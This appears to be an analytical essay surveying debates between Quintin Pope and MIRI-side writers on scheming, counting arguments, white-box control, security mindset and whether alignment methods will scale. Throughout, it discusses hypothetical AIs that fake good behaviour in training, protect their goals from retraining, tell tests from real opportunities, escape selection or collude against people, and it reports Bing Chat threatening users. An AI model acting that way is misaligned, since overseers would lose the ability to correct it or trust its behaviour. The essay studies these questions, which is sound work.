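In late 2023 Pope turned to a different argument for hidden goals. Joe Carlsmith had written a report on "scheming", in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own goals later. One reason to expect scheming is a counting argument. An AI with almost any long-term goal could see that good behaviour in training would help it survive and gain power. Many goals would produce a well-behaved schemer, while few would make an AI behave well for the reasons its trainers want. If training picks from everything that behaves well, a schemer looks likely.

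Pope thought this argument counted the wrong things. By the same reasoning, he wrote, an image generator should draw a llama in its early layers, delete it, and then draw what the user asked for, because there are many possible llamas and only one way to leave the llama out. But training picks settings for a network, and drawing any llama requires many of those settings to have particular values. Far more networks have early layers that do nothing useful than early layers that draw a llama.

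Pope gave no formula, but a toy case shows how this works. Suppose a network has N on-off settings and doing its task fixes k of them. The rest are free, so 2^(N−k) networks do the task. Now suppose a schemer needs m more settings for its goal and for working out that good behaviour serves that goal, and that there are G possible goals. Then

schemers ÷ straightforward networks = G × 2^(N−k−m) ÷ 2^(N−k) = G ÷ 2^m

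With a thousand goals and 20 extra settings, the ratio is about 1 in 1,000. Adding more goals doesn't save the argument, because the network has to use some of its settings to store its goal. Twenty settings can distinguish at most 2^20 goals, and the schemer needs some of those settings for its reasoning.

Pope also expected networks to favour short computations. Suppose a network has ten layers, and each step of a computation has to happen in the layer right after the previous step. A chain of six steps can start in any of the first five layers. Two separate chains of three steps can each start in any of the first eight, which gives 64 combinations. A schemer needs a longer chain because it has to work out from its goal that behaving well is useful before it can start on the task.

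The way to defend Carlsmith's argument is to deny that scheming needs much extra machinery. "Do whatever serves my goal" might be a compact way to produce good performance on thousands of tasks. Pope anticipated this objection and answered that it confuses a short description with a small number of constraints. A short program can run for a long time, but a network needs circuits for everything it computes internally, including the reasoning from the goal to the task. His answer is strong if the model has no other use for such reasoning. But a very capable model will probably need to plan and work out what people want from it anyway, and a schemer could use the same circuits. In the toy case, m then becomes small and we learn little from the count.

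Pope's llama argument makes elaborate deception seem less likely, but it doesn't rule out an AI simply learning the wrong goal. The maze program that seeks green things instead of exits, for example, isn't hiding anything and needs no additional steps.

Pope also pointed out that current models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A. He thought a model that couldn't manage this was very unlikely to reason silently from a private goal to the exact behaviour its trainers would reward. He knew that later models might overcome the failure, but he took it as a sign that hidden reasoning was weak compared with what models could do openly. He also didn't expect long-term goals to form by accident, because they are hard to train into an AI even on purpose. It is difficult to work out which early action deserves credit for a distant result. If models did learn to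 plan flexibly, he thought it would be because developers had trained them on examples of such planning, and that they would use the skill in ways similar to those examples.

Pope admitted he had only skimmed the report's headings and a little of its text. He continued the exchange on X for several more posts, defending the llama comparison against people who thought that having a goal was a special kind of cause.

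How much of this applies to MIRI's views depends on the stage of training. Turner later complained that people had wasted a lot of work on schemers, and named Yudkowsky and Soares among those who had treated them as an obvious result of machine learning. A LessWrong reader objected that most of the people Turner listed were worried about AIs trained to achieve results, and hadn't predicted schemers from next-word prediction alone. Hubinger, also on Turner's list, had guessed that prediction alone would not make models deceptive, but that adding human feedback might change this. Pope meant his argument to cover both stages. Training for results didn't worry him either, because he thought it still taught a model which visible actions to take for a given goal.

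### Models that think about their training

In a 2023 comment, Pope claimed more directly that GPT-4 was aligned because OpenAI had trained it to be, and not because it was "too weak or is biding its time". His evidence was Bing Chat, the Microsoft chatbot built on GPT-4, which had openly threatened and insulted users early that year. He took this to show that models at GPT-4's level don't strategically hide their bad behaviour. It is good evidence that this model wasn't hiding that behaviour, but little evidence about more capable models or about behaviour that a model did manage to conceal.

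Suppose researchers found a more capable model working out in its chain of thought, unprompted, how to answer so that training wouldn't change its values. MIRI's side could fairly say that the model had gone from "I value this" to "so I should act this way while they train me", and that the same reasoning works for bad goals as well as good ones. Pope thought a model very unlikely to take that step silently, so he would have to explain why a model that could take it in writing couldn't also learn to take it without writing it down.

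Pope could fairly reply that reasoning isn't hidden if researchers can read it. He thinks values come from training, so if the model was protecting the values its developers had tried to teach it, that is roughly what he would predict. His 2023 claim about hiding bad behaviour was only about models at GPT-4's level, so a far more capable model that hid bad behaviour wouldn't refute it.

Researchers could test the disagreement by giving a model a known bad goal and checking whether it protects that goal when it can't write out its reasoning. Pope's count of networks gives him reason to expect that this would be rare unless somebody had trained the model to do it. If it were common in ordinary models, that would be strong evidence against the llama comparison.

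## Will present methods of shaping AI keep working?

In their late 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1% and argued that developers have much better tools for shaping an AI than parents have for shaping a child. Parents can reward, punish and set an example, while developers can read and change every number in a network, choose everything it sees, and repeat an experiment as often as they like after resetting the network's memory. Most children still grow up reasonably kind, so Pope and Belrose expected the better tools to work at least as well.

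In December 2023, after a friend asked for his opinion of the essay, Soares posted *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*. He said he had only skimmed the essay and was "unimpressed". Pope replied in a comment, speaking for himself but not for Belrose. Soares had objected to five of the essay's claims and Pope answered him on only three, but this is still the fullest direct exchange between Pope and any of the three MIRI writers.

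### Adjusting a network without understanding it

The essay calls AIs "white boxes" and human brains "black boxes". Soares took this as a claim about understanding. He answered that having all of a network's numbers is very different from knowing what is going on inside it, and that researchers are making slow progress toward understanding. He also worried that researchers who begin to understand a network will probably notice and fix wasteful parts of its design before they understand enough to align it. Their work would then make AI more capable first, unless somebody stopped work on capabilities in the meantime.

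Pope said that Soares had completely misunderstood the essay. Its point was that an optimizer with access to a system's internals controls the system better than one without, even if the person using the optimizer has no idea how the system works.

Suppose a network has a billion numbers and its developers want less of some behaviour. Gradient descent works out how changing each number would affect that behaviour, using about as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the network. If the developers could only observe the network from outside, they would have to nudge one number, run the network, see what changed, and repeat this for every other number. With gradient descent, they don't need to know what any of the numbers mean.

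So Pope was right about what the essay meant, and most of Soares's objection doesn't address it. White-box optimization gives developers good control over what they can measure, but gradient descent only corrects behaviour that shows up in the training score. To detect that the maze program seeks green things, its developers would need a maze with a white exit, or the kind of understanding Soares was talking about.

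Pope and Belrose argued that if an AI were secretly planning to kill people, gradient descent would take the plan's circuitry apart and use it for something that improved performance. The founder of moratorium.ai, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, disagreed in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, arguing that if an AI seeks high scores to serve some goal of its own, training would improve its ability to get them and leave the goal unchanged. Whether it would depends on how much extra machinery a hidden goal needs, which was the subject of Pope's llama argument.

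In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes was tired of arguing about whether AI is a black box or a white box, so he proposed two facts everyone could accept. The first is that if a language model reliably writes "apple" instead of "banana", it might take decades to find a satisfying explanation. The second is that anyone who trains a model can view and adjust all its numbers, which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain. He didn't think either fact was enough to make someone optimistic or pessimistic.

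Byrnes's bigger complaint was that the essay treats language models as a guide to all future AI. He expects the most powerful systems to keep learning as they work, as brains do. Developers might test such an AI thoroughly, but it would keep changing afterwards, even from reading the morning newspaper. He asked Pope and Belrose to disavow the essay if powerful AI turned out to need a very different kind of training.

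In the comments on Byrnes's post, Belrose refused, writing that the argument needed only some form of white-box optimization and that developers could let an AI go on learning during the tests. Belrose also argued that if this made the AI unstable, its abilities would suffer along with its alignment. Another commenter doubted that one newspaper could make a year of close observation worthless. Byrnes mostly agreed about the newspaper, but said the comparison he cared about was with how a person's values can change over years. Letting the AI learn during the tests would work if they ran long enough to show such changes, but a company racing its competitors may not want to wait.

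### Squirrels and cheese

Soares compared the essay's confidence in present methods to that of someone who breeds squirrels that reproduce well and sees no reason to think they would ever invent birth control. Squirrels aren't clever enough to invent it, so the fact that they haven't is little evidence of what smarter squirrels would do.

Pope again objected to evolution analogies. He said that drawing conclusions about machine learning from evolution is only slightly less absurd than drawing conclusions about cheesy humour from dairy products.

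This addresses squirrels as evidence from evolution, but Soares's point doesn't depend on evolution. A bank clerk who has never been alone with the money hasn't shown much by not stealing it. Similarly, good behaviour by an AI that couldn't overpower anyone is weak evidence of how one that could would behave, and the argument about cheese doesn't change that.

The essay's better answer was to put the AI in simulated situations and see what it does. Soares didn't expect this to work for long, because an AI has many ways to tell a real opportunity from a fake one. He suggested that readers imagine being the AI and work out how they would tell the difference. Pope did not respond to this part.

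### Knowing what people want and caring about it

Pope and Belrose also argued that human values are easy to learn. They reasoned that these values can't be very complicated, since nearly everyone in a society shares them and children pick them up within a few years. They also pointed out that language models can already judge complex actions morally. Soares called this argument an "incredibly-common" mistake. He wrote that of course an AI will be able to figure out what humans want, that nobody ever disputed this, and that the hard part is getting it to care.

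In his example, developers train an AI to think like the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI might learn von Neumann's habits of thought perfectly and then, as he might well have done in its place, use them to realize that it isn't human, that strange beings are trying to use it for their own purposes, and that it should work out what it wants before helping them.

Pope replied that Soares had attacked an argument the essay did not make. Pope and Belrose had argued that human values are easy to learn and easy to connect to decisions, so an AI that gradually becomes more capable should become aligned before it can destroy civilisation by itself.

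A commenter correctly pointed out that the essay had argued for this with examples of moral judgement, not of caring. A con artist can tell right from wrong, so a model's skill at moral questions doesn't show how it will act.

Pope had given a better reason in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not reward them for wanting it. An AI comes across human values throughout its training, so it will have a concept of them that rewards can strengthen. On this view, having the concept doesn't by itself make an AI care about human values, but it makes caring about them much easier to train. The argument leaves open whether training will strengthen that concept or a similar one, such as the concept of whatever gets a good rating.

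Pope's argument about order also depends on the AI keeping its values as it becomes more capable. The essay argued that an AI that learns morality first will want to help people make sure it stays moral. The founder of moratorium.ai accepted this for an AI that was smart and coherent enough to protect its values, but thought that current models only have a messy collection of habits that people happen to like. On this view, when training builds a better planner inside the network, that planner could score well with many different goals, so nothing in particular would make it inherit the old ones. Soares likewise expected an AI to care about things that match human wishes in training but stop matching them once it is more capable. Pope therefore had an answer to the charge of confusing knowledge with care, but Soares could accept his order of events and still expect the values to fail later.

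Matthew Barnett, who has long argued with MIRI about these questions, asked Soares what would convince him that developers were making progress on getting AI to care, short of a nearly perfect account of a network's internals. Barnett wrote that GPT-4 carries out requests as well as understanding them. He compared this to being helped by a stranger when you were in trouble. You would think it a little more likely that the stranger cared about you, even though the help might be part of a long scheme to gain power. Barnett didn't consider GPT-4's behavior very strong evidence of caring, but he thought it was wrong to call it mere understanding.

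How strong it is depends on a ratio:

P(AI helps | it cares) ÷ P(AI helps | it doesn't care)

Seeing an AI help should double the odds that it cares if an uncaring AI would help only half as often as a caring one. But if an uncaring AI would help just as reliably to please its trainers, seeing it help should not change the odds. Barnett thinks this is unlikely with present models because they understand too little about their situation. His argument gets weaker as models learn more about how people train and test them.

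Soares is not known to have answered Barnett, but another reader did. He said a good theoretical argument would be enough, such as the argument that animals care for their young because the genes of those that don't are less likely to survive. Barnett was surprised, because he expected the reader to reject an equally loose argument about AI, even though developers select for what they want more directly than evolution does. The reader answered that selection only works while it continues, and an AI may be able to change its surroundings and the pressures on it. This is a real difference, but it makes evidence hard to get, because nobody can observe how an AI behaves after escaping selection until it has escaped.

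### A theory that has to work the first time

Soares expects developers to form a theory of how AIs think by experimenting on systems that can't overpower humanity, and then to have to rely on that theory for a system that can. He doubts the theory will hold, because first theories usually fail somewhere. Newtonian mechanics passed a huge number of tests and still turned out to be wrong at high energies. Physicists were able to study that failure and find a better theory, but developers couldn't use negative feedback to retrain an AI that had already taken over.

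Pope's reply skips this argument, although it is probably the most important one in Soares's post. The physics example is less frightening than Soares makes it sound, because Newton's laws become inaccurate gradually. At a tenth of the speed of light, his formula for kinetic energy is still less than 1% too low. If theories of AI fail like that, weaker systems will give some warning. But Soares is worried about an AI whose behaviour changes when it first sees a real chance to win, and which would have a reason to give no warning before then.

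The essay proposed to get around the problem by avoiding any great leap. Each generation of controllable AIs would help control the next, and this could go on indefinitely. A commenter on Byrnes's post thought this would work if each generation properly aligned the next, but might not if developers could only keep each generation from doing serious harm while it worked for them. In that case, AIs smarter than people might all cooperate until they were given tasks that people couldn't check, and then turn on people together.

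Another commenter worried that AIs would speed up dangerous research as much as alignment research. This is close to the problem Soares raised about the order of discoveries. The reply was that alignment might take less work than building an AI nobody can control. Neither person estimated how much work either would take.

Yudkowsky recommends a "security mindset", the habit of assuming that a system is unsafe until there is a strong argument that it can't fail. The phrase comes from the computer-security expert Bruce Schneier, who described it as thinking like an attacker. In his podcast essay, Pope rejected it as a guide to machine learning. He took it to mean that intuitions from computer security predict well which alignment research will be difficult or valuable, and he saw no reason why they should.

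LessWrong users later argued about this in *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI*. Those on Pope's side pointed out that neural networks tolerate changes that would break other systems. A model will generally still work if you double its size, whereas a rocket may explode if you arbitrarily double its fuel. Removing some of a language model's weights at random does very little, even though changing one bit can crash an ordinary program.

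A critic replied that Pope had misunderstood the term. Schneier's first example, a company that sold ant farms by mail, had nothing to do with software. He meant a habit of looking for ways to make things fail, which applies to tough systems as well as delicate ones. The critic was right. A system that survives random damage may still fail when someone looks for its weak points. Superhuman Go programs, for example, lost to simple strategies that exploited gaps in their play.

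One of Pope's defenders answered that such failures aren't misalignment. He also thought that people get too much credit for imagining disasters, since everyone forgets the ones that never happen, and that they should get credit only after demonstrating a failure. That rule makes sense when people can survive the failure, but Soares thinks they wouldn't survive this one. The rule could still apply to smaller failures that would come first. Yudkowsky's replies under the podcast essay were about self-improvement, and neither he nor Bensinger is known to have discussed security mindset with Pope.

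### Pope's debate with Shapira

Pope came closer to answering the single-try argument in a debate with Shapira. In 2023 he had challenged Shapira on X for comparing alignment plans with perpetual-motion machines, which a physicist can reject without finding the faulty part. The two then debated live on X in October 2023, in a conversation that Shapira published as *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*

Pope said at the start that alignment had probably been "basically solved" for a couple of years, by training on human feedback and by imitating people. He compared it to car suspension. A 1960s suspension would do badly in a fast modern car, but engineers know how to design suspensions and will be able to build the next one.

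Shapira answered that feedback only works while people are competent to give it. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence that looks harmless, somebody might approve it, and everyone could be dead two days later. Pope replied that an AI could only become that good at bioengineering by learning from data that separated good work from bad, and that people would understand at least some of that data. But data that shows which designs work doesn't necessarily show which ones people would want. A laboratory test could teach an AI that a virus spreads well without teaching it not to release the virus. Developers would have to teach it which designs people want, and Shapira's point was that they may not be able to tell.

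Shapira repeatedly asked Pope whether human feedback would align a hypothetical AI that could find actions to achieve any goal it was given. Pope found the premise too vague and didn't think future AIs would look like that. Even if they did, he said, their training data would determine what they used their planning for. He granted that an AI that could generalise further from its data might surprise people with its abilities, but said it would also generalise better from feedback about how to behave. Shapira pointed out that OpenAI didn't expect its feedback methods to be enough for superintelligence, but Pope thought OpenAI was too pessimistic.

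In the questions afterwards, Pope argued that an overseer needn't be as smart as the system it oversees. In the brain, he said, a fairly stupid system rewards a much smarter learning system, and this produces human values. Shapira replied that the reward system works because it usually gets another chance to respond, and that an AI that suddenly became far more powerful might not allow another chance. Soares makes the same argument. Pope said only that he didn't expect such a sudden increase in power, and the debate ended there.

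Pope also argued that one bad actor with a dangerous AI would lose to the majority, who would have far more computing power and could use it to find inputs that made the attacker's AI "go completely insane". He may be right, but his argument depends on AIs being easy to break for someone who searches hard enough, and that weakness is a reason for a security mindset.

Pope put the probability of doom at 4%. Shapira had put it at about 50% by 2040, and said he had moved slightly because Pope made survival a little less impossible to imagine.

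### Who misread whom

Pope accused Soares of skimming the essay only until he could match it to arguments he had already dismissed, and then repeating his old answers. The accusation seems right about white boxes, though Byrnes had noted that different fields use the term differently. It is only partly right about values, because the essay's own examples made Soares's reading a natural one. Soares was also repeating a point MIRI's side had made before, since item 16 of *A List of Lethalities* is about what an AI pursues, not what it knows. Pope, who admitted to skimming Soares, did not address the arguments about the order of discoveries and the single try, neither of which rests on a misreading.

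EA Forum readers voted Soares's post down to −17. One reader thought that anyone without time to read an essay doesn't have time to post about it. Another found even hasty thoughts from one of the main participants useful, because they showed where the debate stood.

Two years later, Barnett made a harsher complaint with Erdil and Besiroglu in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), an essay on the website of their company, Mechanize. They wrote that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world, but that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text for them to answer. However, Yudkowsky had offered Pope a text in 2023, when he told Pope to pick an item from his list. A reader of the essay objected that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated people who would accept only one kind of evidence.

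The title's charge partly fits the single-try argument, because the only complete test would be the catastrophe itself. But people can test some of the argument's assumptions, such as whether AIs can tell an experiment from real use and whether the values they learn in training survive as they become more capable.

One reader of Soares's post asked for a dialogue between the two sides, saying hundreds of people's career decisions depended on these arguments. Belrose offered Soares one and said the optimists were working on posts that would criticise the case for pessimism more directly. There is no record that the dialogue took place or that Soares answered Pope's comment.

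Soares did talk that month with Ronny Fernandez, after somebody suggested that Fernandez might be able to explain Pope and Belrose's arguments. Fernandez had changed his mind somewhat after talking to Pope, but he and Soares still agreed that an AI was very unlikely to turn out friendly if nobody tried to align it. Soares guessed that about 33 features of its mind, each with ten possible settings, would all have to come out right, making the odds about one in 10^33. He added that these weren't his real odds of success, partly because people will at least try to align AI. Pope and Belrose's essay against counting arguments came out two months later.
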